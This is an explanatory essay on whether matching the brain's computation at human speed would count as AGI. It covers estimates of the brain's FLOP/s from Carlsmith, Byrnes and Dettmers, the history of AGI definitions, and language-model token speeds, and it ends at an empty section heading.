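# Would human-level compute at human speed amount to artificial general intelligence?

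## What does the proposal say, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of what a capable person can do, rather than one job such as playing chess. In 1970, long before the term existed, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", which is still a fair description of the idea. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, which is about how hard people find it to agree on what would count as AGI, mentions this prediction. Several companies have made AGI their goal, and claims that it has already arrived are increasingly common. Whether such a claim is true depends on how AGI is defined as well as on what the machines can do.

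The proposal defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in terms of hardware. A brain processes information, so it makes some sense to estimate how much computation it does per second. According to the proposal, AGI exists once someone builds a machine that does as much, fast enough to keep pace with a person's thinking. Part of the appeal is that nobody has to design a test. An engineer can look up a chip's speed on its data sheet, whereas any test of ability invites arguments about which tasks count and which people the machine has to match.

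### Compute, and two ways of counting it

"Compute" is short for computing resources, so a company that rents a thousand graphics chips for a month is buying compute. Researchers usually measure it by counting steps of arithmetic. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step, such as multiplying 3.2 by 0.7, and FLOP/s is the number of steps per second. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 post *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, which introduces a long study he wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives two reference points. A V100, a graphics chip that then cost about $10,000, performs up to about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, equal to about four thousand V100s.

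Newcomers often confuse two quantities that are both called compute. One is running compute, the rate of computation, in FLOP/s, that a finished system needs to operate. Any figure for AGI is a guess, and the guesses vary widely. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. One RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, delivers close to that (8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s).

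Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a system before anyone uses it. A thousand V100s at full speed for thirty days would supply about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and two thousand would supply the same total in fifteen days. The proposal concerns running compute and sets no requirement on training, although Carlsmith warns that creating or training a system as capable as the brain is "a substantial further challenge", beyond building a computer that could in principle run it.

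"At human speed" means that the machine finishes a piece of thinking in about the time a person would need. FLOP/s alone does not measure this, because a machine may do a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel and still take a long time over any one chain of reasoning.

### Three claims that sound alike

Somebody who says that human-level compute at human speed amounts to AGI could mean any of the following.

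- The compute definition: a machine with as much compute as a brain, running at human speed, is AGI for that reason alone.
- The hardware forecast: once machines like that exist, AGI will soon follow, because people will find the software to run on them.
- The capability definition: AGI is a system that does what a human does, about as fast as a human does it, on whatever hardware.

The compute definition stipulates what "AGI" means, so no experiment could refute it, but we can still ask whether it picks out anything worth naming. Taken literally, it ignores what the machine is computing. If Byrnes's FLOP/s estimate is right, a gaming card rendering a racing game nearly qualifies as an AGI, and two together would easily qualify. A defender would presumably answer that the machine has to be running the right computation. That answer is sensible, but it gives up the definition, because the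 program would then make the machine an AGI, and the FLOP/s would only be needed to run it fast enough.

Events can prove the hardware forecast wrong, unlike a definition, if it includes a date for the hardware and a definite length for "soon". Its best-known advocate is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that software follows hardware. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) sets out the forecast in steps. He reviews estimates of the brain's processing power, asks how long computers will take to reach it, and then separately considers ways of creating the software. He would not have needed that last step if he had thought the hardware was AGI by definition. From this analysis he outlines a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

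The capability definition sets no FLOP/s threshold. A capable system will need some amount of compute, but the definition cannot fix that amount in advance. Byrnes uses this definition when he writes of "human-level human-speed AGI", although the phrase resembles the compute definition. He starts from the ability, asks what hardware would support it, and concludes that one retail gaming card would probably be plenty.

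A computer with as much compute as a human brain but no useful software would be AGI by the compute definition but not by the capability definition. The reverse would be true of a program efficient enough to meet the capability definition on a machine with less compute than a brain.

People slide from one claim to another, largely because "human-level" can describe both hardware and AI. An author estimates the brain's FLOP/s, extends a trend in chip prices, and predicts the year human-level hardware will arrive. A few paragraphs later, or in someone else's summary, that year is given as the date of human-level AI, with no argument for the step. The step would follow from the compute definition, or from the hardware forecast with no lag between hardware and AI, but the reader cannot tell which the author had in mind.

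The research group AI Impacts kept the hardware milestone separate from AGI by giving it its own name. Its *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines "human-level hardware" as hardware that performs as many computations per second as a human brain at a similar cost, and gives a 30% chance that such hardware already existed. Hardware that fast at any price must arrive at least as early as hardware that fast at a brain's price. So a reader who accepted this estimate and defined AGI by compute would have had to conclude that there was at least a 30% chance that AGI already existed. AI Impacts made no such claim, which would have sounded absurd under the ordinary meaning of AGI.

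It is hard to find a writer who explicitly states and defends the compute definition. It appears mostly as an assumption in forecasts that treat the date when hardware reaches human-level compute as the date of AGI. Carlsmith notes that some classic analyses, particularly those of Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, emphasize when available hardware would be "equivalent" in some sense to the brain. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the hardware would be a mind.

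Carlsmith's analysis also exposes a difficulty in the compute definition. He sorts the possible meanings of "FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" into four groups and finds problems with each. He settles for a compute budget "big enough, in principle, to perform the tasks in question" and does not claim that any one figure is uniquely equivalent to the brain. Anyone who uses such a number in the compute definition is therefore already relying on some idea of what the brain can do, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

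### Gubrud's definition of 1997

The comparison with the brain is as old as the term "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used the term in a paper for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) treat as its original use in *Position: Levels of AGI*. Gubrud was writing about war, and he feared that factories able to copy themselves would let rival states multiply their arsenals in days or hours, so that neither side could risk letting the other start first. He had a similar worry about advanced AI, which could replace the people in arms production and military command. He thought that reliance on people, who get tired and go home, had limited the pace of the Cold War arms race.

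Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, defined AGI as AI that can match or exceed the brain "in complexity and speed", learn general knowledge and reason with it, and serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. A system must meet all three conditions, and brain-scale hardware could meet at most the first. Even that is uncertain, because he never explained how to measure complexity. He gave no count of operations per second, but remarked that the active elements of electronic computers already pass signals a million times faster than neurons and might one day also be more numerous and more densely packed.

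He then wrote that the systems may be modelled on the brain but need not be, and that they need not be conscious. They only have to be able to replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence or planning a battle. This is in effect a definition by capability, though it opens with a comparison to the brain. Morris and colleagues, who want to define AGI by capabilities alone, object to that comparison, pointing out that the systems behind recent progress do not depend on learning the way humans learn.

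The same paper contains the hardware forecast. Citing Moravec, Gubrud wrote that simple extrapolations showed computers equalling and then overtaking human brains "on a per-cost basis, within a few decades". His next sentence is about what will happen when computers replace brains in arms production and war. Gubrud knew that software was a separate requirement, although someone reading quickly could take the extrapolation as sufficient grounds for the replacement. One of his worst cases was that the design and software of advanced AI would already exist when nanotechnology arrived, so that a sudden abundance of hardware would lift machines well beyond the human level. In that scenario the software is ready before the hardware, the opposite of the order Moravec's followers expected.

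Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized the term among computer scientists a few years later. They described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, without the earlier comparison to the brain's complexity and speed.

### Cannell's "brain parity" and the reply to it

The comparison reappeared in 2022 in *Brain Efficiency*, a long online essay by Jacob Cannell. The essay examines how close the brain comes to the physical limits on computing, especially in its energy use. Cannell explained why this mattered by saying that AGI "is implicitly/explicitly defined in terms of brain parity", but he didn't argue for that definition. He used it as a reference point for a different argument, about how much machines could improve after matching the brain. If the brain falls short of the practical limits by a factor of a million, chips could still improve a millionfold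 after matching it. That would take perhaps two decades at the rate of progress at the time, though AI that improved itself might do it much faster. If the brain is already near the limits, machines that match it will have little room left to improve, and any later surge will be slower.

One commenter, almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, rejected the premise. He refers in the discussion to "my birds brains planes post", and Kokotajlo wrote *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. That post argues that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that advanced AI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce efficient designs even where a crude one would work nearly as well. In his reply to Cannell, he applied the same reasoning to the definition of AGI. He wrote that AGI means software that can match the brain at every intellectual task of importance, "cost be damned", and that the field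 no more aims to match the brain's energy use than aircraft designers aim to match a bird's. He was attacking a definition by energy efficiency, not one by FLOP/s, but the definition he proposed instead excludes both.

Cannell argued that energy matters for economic reasons, because an AGI that wasted too much of it could not compete with human workers. He did not defend the compute definition, and his other comments are hard to reconcile with it. He estimated that one graphics chip of 2021 had enough compute to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About a thousand chips together would have enough memory, and could run about a thousand copies at once. Clusters of that size already existed, so under the compute definition AGI would already have existed when he wrote. Cannell clearly thought it did not. He told another commenter, "We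 are limited by algorithmic knowledge", and said that with that knowledge people would already be training AGI.

In another exchange, somebody asked him to imagine an algorithm that did everything a human brain does, and did it better, with a millionth of the compute. He doubted that such an algorithm exists in our world, but he allowed that AGI would come earlier in a world where it did. So he was willing to call a system AGI even if it used a millionth of the brain's compute, provided that it could do what a brain does.

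By then Cannell and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how people would reach AGI. Both defined AGI by what a system can do, and both accepted that the price of electricity was not delaying the first one. Cannell thought the missing piece was knowledge of how the brain learns. Kokotajlo thought it more likely that somebody would scale up existing kinds of model on enormous supercomputers, using far more energy than a brain, before anyone had an insight good enough to run a thousand AGIs on a thousand chips from 2021.

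## How much computation does a human brain do?

The compute definition requires an estimate of the brain's computing speed, which can't be looked up like a computer's. Published estimates of the computation needed to do a brain's work range from about 10^12 FLOP/s to more than 10^21, a billionfold difference. One gaming graphics card can nearly reach 10^14 FLOP/s, while reaching 10^21 would take about 2,500 machines like the Fugaku supercomputer.

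For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) surveyed existing estimates, consulted more than thirty experts and worked through four ways of making new estimates. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, warns repeatedly that the science is far from settled.

### Simulating a brain or matching one

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from disagreement about how neurons work, but a lot of it comes from people answering different questions. Carlsmith imagines someone asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to. Bricks can make a bridge, but the question has no answer until we know what the bricks have to achieve.

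The brain's FLOP/s could mean the computation needed to do what a brain does by any method, or only by a brain-like method, which requires deciding how brain-like it must be. It could also mean the computation used by a system that engineers could realistically discover, which depends on their training methods as well as on the brain. Or it could mean a rating of the brain like the one given to a manufactured computer, though Carlsmith thinks this idea either reduces to one of the others or raises problems of its own.

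The relevant quantity for AGI is the least computation that any method would need, which is hard to estimate directly. Carlsmith's estimates are of an amount that would be enough, which may be much more than necessary. Similarly, if an existing bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to build a bridge, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

Simulating the brain's biology can take far more computation. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a fibre whose branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it usually releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Most synapses are on the receiving neuron's branching dendrites. A simulation might reproduce only the spikes, or also the chemistry inside each cell, or even single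 molecules. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed at several of these levels of detail in 2008, and Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who builds brain simulations, has also given estimates. Carlsmith's survey collects these figures.

| What the simulation reproduces | FLOP/s | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of populations of neurons | 10^15 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
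| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| The brain "in great detail" | 10^18 | Markram, reported in 2012 |
| The chemistry of each cell's metabolism | 10^25 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| The brain's molecules, in real time | 4 × 10^29 | Markram, 2018 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | Sandberg and Bostrom |

Sandberg and Bostrom also reported an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, where the consensus was that a successful emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between individual spikes and cell metabolism, or between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The attendees were not a neutral sample, however. All these figures are for copying a brain. A machine that only had to do the same tasks as a brain could presumably leave out much of the detail, but it is hard to know how much.

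### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which starts from the brain's parts. He argues that a process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can ignore everything else inside the cell. The estimate is the sum of the FLOP/s needed for ordinary signalling between neurons, for learning, and for any other kind of signalling.

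Ordinary signalling is mostly a matter of multiplication. The number of synapses times the average firing rate gives the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second. Multiplying that by the FLOP needed to work out the effect of one arrival gives FLOP/s. Carlsmith's summary for Open Philanthropy has these ranges:

| Quantity | Low | High | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 times |
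| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 times |
| FLOP per spike at each synapse | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 times |

Varying the FLOP per spike changes the estimate as much as varying the synapse count and the firing rate together. It is also the hardest of the three to estimate. Researchers can at least try to count synapses and record firing rates, but the FLOP per spike depends on which details of a neuron's behaviour matter for thinking, and nobody knows that. One FLOP is about right if each arriving spike only adds a fixed amount, the synapse's weight, to a running total in the receiving neuron. The figure of 100 allows for more complicated behaviour.

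An estimate based on counting the spikes that arrive at synapses might allow too little computation for each arrival. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues described a deep neural network that imitates a neuron, and it takes so much computation to run that it could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. With 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second, that is between a million and a hundred million FLOP for each one.

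Determining whether each neuron fires also takes computation. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10^11 neurons again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. The top of the range would be enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents across a cell's membrane, and he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that more than necessary. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, partly because some of the changes involved happen slowly.

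The brain also signals in other ways, including through chemicals that drift between cells, electric fields, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Carlsmith accepts that some of these may be important, but he doubts that they add much to the total computation. They tend to be slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes, and for some of them the connection with thinking is unclear.

Earlier writers made similar estimates, which differ mainly because they chose different synapse counts and firing rates. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom assumed that signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second and estimated 10^17 operations a second. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil assumed 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each, and a reset time of five milliseconds, which allows each connection to act 200 times a second. He rounded the result to 10^16 synaptic events a second.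 At Carlsmith's firing rates, the same 10^14 connections would produce only 10^13 to 10^14 events a second.

Kurzweil's book gives two figures, and people who quote him do not always say which they mean. According to Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Kurzweil allowed 10^3 calculations for each synaptic event and so put a full emulation of the brain, which simulates its biology, at 10^19 calculations per second. He thought 10^16 per second was enough for "functional equivalence", or matching what the brain does, because working models of brain regions need far less computation than a count of their neural components would suggest.

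### Scaling up from one region

One way to estimate the brain's computation is to take a program that already does the job of some part of the brain, measure how much computation it uses, and scale up. This avoids having to decide which details of a neuron matter, because the program only has to match that part's performance, not simulate its cells. Moravec used this method in 1988 with the retina, the thin layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that doing the retina's work would take 10^9 calculations per second and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain.

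Moravec assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion, but Carlsmith points out in the Open Philanthropy summary that it can also anticipate motion, adapt to different lighting, and signal when something it predicted fails to appear. Researchers have since built deep neural networks that predict how the retina's output cells will fire. Scaling those up to a whole retina suggests about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure.

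Scaling from the retina to the whole brain adds another large uncertainty. The scaling factor is anywhere between a thousand and a million, depending on whether we compare mass, volume, energy use, neurons or synapses. Moravec's retina estimate then gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and the neural network estimates give 10^16 to 10^20, so the two ranges do not overlap. Carlsmith takes the higher range as weak evidence that his own range of 10^13 to 10^17 is too low. But he also suspects that the networks use many more FLOP than the task requires. The retina is also unrepresentative of the brain, because it is more specialized than the rest and less able to change with experience.

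He also makes an estimate from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP to sort a picture into one of a thousand categories. People can recognize about ten images a second, so the classifier would need 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. If a classifier as good as a person would need a hundred times more, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and this kind of classification uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, the whole visual cortex would come to 10^14 FLOP/s. It has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would come to between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s.

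The hundredfold allowance and the 1% are guesses that Carlsmith calls "very made-up". More and less generous guesses give answers between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17. The exercise is still somewhat useful, because only rather extreme assumptions push the answer far above 10^17.

Others have used the same approach. Kurzweil got 10^14 from a model of how people locate sounds, and 10^15 from a simulation of 10^4 neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Eric Drexler compared the brain with systems for recognizing images, transcribing speech and translating text, and concluded in 2019 that 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough. Several of these estimates are close, but they all depend on a guess about how much of the brain the program replaces.

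### Energy and communication

Physics might set an upper limit on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least a certain tiny amount of energy. Ordinary computers erase bits whenever they do arithmetic, so an ideal computer running on the brain's power supply of about 20 watts could perform only a limited number of FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts the limit at about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. It falls to about 10^21 if each operation handles eight-bit numbers, and to about 10^19 if the computer multiplies numbers the way current chips do.

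The brain's energy budget alone doesn't prove that 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would be enough to match it. The brain need not work by anything like ordinary arithmetic, and in theory a machine can do arbitrarily complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Several experts Carlsmith consulted were nonetheless confident that the brain does far less computation than this limit allows, and he thinks they are probably right. A typical spike in the cortex uses between 10^10 and 10^11 times the basic unit of heat energy at body temperature. Much of that energy runs ion pumps along the fibre as the spike travels, which moves information without computing anything.

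Another estimate is based on how fast the brain moves information. Large computers are often held back by how long data takes to reach their processors, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* suggests that the brain may have the same bottleneck, since it spends at least 10% of its energy on communication. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second and comes from a supercomputer benchmark. The machine searches a huge random network of points joined by lines, or edges, and its score is the number of edges it can follow each second. A brain can't take the test, but it is also a network, so AI Impacts treats every spike crossing a synapse as one edge. Multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second gives between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

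*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) concluded that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia, the supercomputer that then held the record at 2.3 × 10^13 traversed edges per second. Power here means how many signals a system can move in a given time. AI Impacts treats the figure as a minimum for simulating the brain's connections and firing, and Grace notes that emulating a brain is a different task from replicating what it can do.

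To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts used eight leading supercomputers, which performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain had the same proportions, it would do between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This estimate starts from nearly the same counts of synapses and spikes as Carlsmith's, so it gives little independent support to the upper part of his range. The main difference is that it uses 500 to 600 FLOP per spike where he uses 1 to 100, and the higher figure comes from how engineers happened to balance their supercomputers. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication capacity with that of a V100 graphics chip. He thought the chip was at least as good, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith had not vetted either argument.

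### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he found no consensus among the experts.

Within the mechanistic method, Carlsmith finds the arguments for going below 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s stronger than those for going above it. Neurons are noisy and many of them do much the same thing, so modelling every one may be wasteful. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable parts, limit its energy use, and improve it without starting over. Counting an ordinary computer's parts the way the mechanistic method counts synapses could also overestimate the computer's FLOP/s. However, Carlsmith acknowledges that his view may be biased because the experts who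 agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

The limited state of neuroscience is a reason to distrust these estimates. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulation of an old microprocessor, the 6502, in which they could observe and alter anything. The methods turned up interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information. Better measurements of the brain might therefore not be enough to settle how many FLOP to count for each spike.

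### The low view: one gaming card

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's synapse count and lowers it at each step. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% chance that a single January 2023 gaming PC with an RTX 4090 card could run a human-level AGI at human speed.

The 75% depends on generous assumptions: somebody has already worked out how to build and train an AGI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, the method has been common knowledge for three years, and people have used that time to make it more efficient. The figure therefore covers only the compute needed to run the AGI, not whether anyone will write the program.

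Byrnes thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better estimate than 10^15, a figure he traces partly to an unexplained number in one of Markram's talks. He also prefers 0.1 spikes a second to 1, and one FLOP per spike to anything higher. These choices give 10^13 FLOP/s. He would then cut this figure further, perhaps by a factor of 100, though he says he offers no justification for that number. His reason for a large cut is that simulating a device is a wasteful way to get its results. For example, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies two numbers takes a laptop thousands of times as much work as multiplying them directly.

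In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate the console perfectly struggled to do it in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Rougher imitations had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, because the people who wrote them knew which details a player would notice. Nobody yet knows which details of the brain matter in this way, so the estimate has to assume that the AGI algorithm has been found.

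A commenter on the post accepted 10^14 spike arrivals a second as a fair estimate but still thought one RTX 4090 was far too small. The card reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrices, which are full grids of numbers. Each neuron in the brain connects to only a fraction of those around it, so a card that stores the connections as a full grid spends most of its time multiplying by zero. The commenter estimated that the grid would have 10^15 entries and need updating 100 times a second, which comes to 10^17 FLOP/s. The card would also have to fetch about 10^14 bytes a second from memory but can manage only 10^12, so the work would need a hundred cards.

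Byrnes does not think an AGI would have to consult anywhere near 10^14 separate values. He first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read a hundred times a second. In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorized at least 9,000 books. He kept the 75%, saying he had already left some slack, although 100 gigabytes is several times the capacity of the card's own memory.

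He also doubts that the brain's large number of synapses saves it any computation. He estimates that the parts of the cortex that handle language and general concepts use about 3 × 10^12 FLOP for a thought lasting a third of a second, and that the language model GPT-3 uses about a tenth of that for something vaguely comparable. The commenter redid the calculation and found the two amounts roughly equal.

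The brain's sparse connections are a good objection to running a copy of its wiring on a gaming card. Byrnes has in mind a different program that does the same job, and the objection applies to it only if it must also be large and sparse. His main worry is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with scale.

The question is far from settled, and other people's guesses vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has suggested that a superintelligence could probably fit human-equivalent intelligence onto a 286, a 1982 Intel chip. When Byrnes wrote his post, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That forecast was for a system five years after its first demonstration, and the test was less demanding than matching von Neumann.

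### The high view: 10^21 or more

Dettmers (2015) estimated that the brain performs at least 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Dettmers, a deep learning researcher, thinks a single neuron does about as much processing as a small convolutional network, a program that recognizes images by passing small filters over them. His main evidence is that dendrites can produce their own spikes. If dendrites do their own processing, a neuron does a good deal of computation before any signal reaches the cell body. According to Dettmers, researchers lacked good data on how much these spikes contribute until about 2013, and earlier models of the brain's complexity left them out. Kurzweil did allow for interactions between signals in the dendrites, which is why his figure of 10^19 includes 10^3 calculations for each synaptic event.

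Dettmers argues that nearly all of the brain's computation happens in the cerebellum, where about 100 million large neurons called Purkinje cells have some 100,000 synapses each. He models the dendrites of one Purkinje cell as a filter with 10 branches on each of 1,000 dendrites, over five time steps. He bases the five steps on findings from psychology that people take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognize an object reliably, or two to six frames of video.

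Multiplying his figures for the Purkinje cells gives 5 × 10^20, roughly half his total. The figures are 10^8 cells, 10^5 synapses per cell, 10^4 branches per cell, a factor of 25 if both the synapses and the branches have five time steps, and about 200 firings a second, the rate he quotes for an average neuron.

Critics reply that most of these multiplications are unnecessary. Each synapse sits on one branch, so a program doesn't need to pair it with each of the other 9,999 branches. It could work out what happens at every synapse and then combine the results branch by branch, so the number of calculations would depend on the number of synapses plus the number of branches. For a Purkinje cell, this means about 110,000 calculations instead of a billion. That change alone lowers the estimate from 5 × 10^20 to about 5 × 10^16, which is within Carlsmith's range. A program could also keep a record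 of the cell's state and update it, instead of going back over five past steps each time.

Dettmers has reasons to think his figure is too low. It leaves out glia, the shape of the dendrites, and the proteins and genes that change a neuron's behaviour over minutes or hours. It also leaves out learning, because nobody knows how the brain learns. Carlsmith would reply that these processes matter only through the signals neurons send, and that slow processes take little compute to model. That argument is stronger for a gene that switches on over an hour than for fast processing inside dendrites, where experts disagree about how much detail a model needs.

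A correct estimate of the computation needed to imitate every neuron would be a lower bound for simulating the brain, but treating it as a lower bound for AGI requires a further argument. Dettmers argues that because the brain uses so much energy, evolution must have optimized it heavily, and that it is naive to expect general intelligence from much less computation when we don't even understand how the brain learns. He accepts that an AI need not copy everything in the brain, just as an aeroplane is far simpler than a bird, but he asks which parts it can leave out.

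The usual answer is that evolution was optimizing for something else. A brain has to run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, while a data centre does not. Programmers also have shortcuts that neurons may lack, such as the fast Fourier transform, which can produce the same result as a large convolution in far fewer steps. These points don't prove that 10^21 FLOP/s is too high but, like Kokotajlo's argument about birds and planes, they make the brain's design a poor guide to the least computation that could do the same work. Carlsmith gives a probability of less than 10% to the strong version of Dettmers's claim, that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

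Estimates of how much computation the brain does depend heavily on the estimator's starting assumptions. Carlsmith found that some experts start with simple neuron models that have had some success, and want strong reasons to add anything. Others start with the full complexity of the cell and want proof that a simpler model captures everything that matters. Neither group can give the other the evidence it wants, because so little is known about what most brain circuits do.

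## What would it mean for a machine to think at human speed?

The brain has no single clock rate, although people sometimes describe human speed as a "human clock rate". Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) point out in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* that no central clock synchronizes the brain's parts, and that patterns of activity come and go in different regions at 5 to 80 cycles a second. Firing rates don't give a single figure either. Carlsmith's average is 0.1 to 1 spikes a second for each neuron, while Bostrom puts the peak at about 200. Depending on the measure, one could defend a clock rate for the brain anywhere from 0.1 to 200 hertz (times per second).

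Computer chips have a clock, a signal that paces their circuits and ticks billions of times a second. Bostrom compared a fast neuron's 200 hertz with an ordinary processor's 2 gigahertz, a ratio of ten million. Yudkowsky made a similar comparison in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. If that ratio measured speed of thought, a computer with the right program would do a year of human thinking in about three seconds.

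But neither number measures how long a thought takes. The brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, long enough for a neuron at its peak rate to fire twenty times. The brain needs so few steps in a row because billions of neurons work at once. A chip's clock ticks 200 million times in that time, but the chip may need a great many of them to do anything useful.

### From clock ticks to words

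In 2024, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, worked out how many clock ticks a language model's basic operations take. His example in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* was a model running on an A100, a graphics processor (GPU) with a 1.41-gigahertz clock. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next store takes 200 to 350. Language models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, and any such multiplication takes the A100 at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One big enough to use the chip efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds, or about 140,000 ticks.

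The model then has to do many of these multiplications one after another. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. To produce one, the model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which needs the previous layer's result. Erdil assumed 100 layers with two multiplications in each, so the calculation is:

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second.

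During those 20 milliseconds, the chip's clock ticks 28 million times and a neuron at its peak rate fires four times. Erdil estimates that 50 tokens is about twenty words, whereas a person typing quickly writes perhaps one word a second. The model therefore produces text about twenty times faster than a person, which is far less than ten million times.

One commenter objected that neither a neuron's firing interval nor a clock tick is the length of a thought. Erdil agreed, and said this was a reason to stop using either measure.

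His 2024 calculation leaves out another delay, which is the time it takes to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives an equation for a model that fits on one GPU:

time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

Here N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, and B is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read per second. The chip handles b requests together and runs at C FLOP/s. The first term is the time needed to read all the weights, and the second is the time needed for the arithmetic.

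An H100, the successor to the A100, holds 80 gigabytes and can read all of it in about 24 milliseconds, which limits a model that fills that memory to about 41 tokens a second. If each weight is one byte, the arithmetic for a single token takes only 0.08 milliseconds. The chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory, so it could serve about 300 requests in the same 24 milliseconds. This time is close to the earlier figure of 20 milliseconds partly by luck, since the earlier figure came from chained multiplications, not memory reads.

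Spreading the weights over several GPUs reduces the time needed to read them, because each chip reads only its share. But the chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer, which takes longer with more chips. Past a certain number, adding chips slows the model down. By Erdil's simplest estimate, GPT-3 would run fastest on 42 H100s, at 148 tokens a second. He concludes that for large installations, communication delays limit speed more than memory bandwidth does.

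An increase in FLOP/s therefore does not always bring a proportional increase in speed. An H100 does about ten times as much arithmetic per second as a V100, Carlsmith's reference chip. But according to Erdil's fuller model, Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, can generate at most 105 tokens a second on V100s and 152 on H100s.

Software can also change a model's speed on the same hardware. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It accepts or replaces these predictions using a rule that leaves the statistics of the large model's output unchanged. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding roughly doubles the speed of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 at about the same cost.

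### How fast the models of 2026 are

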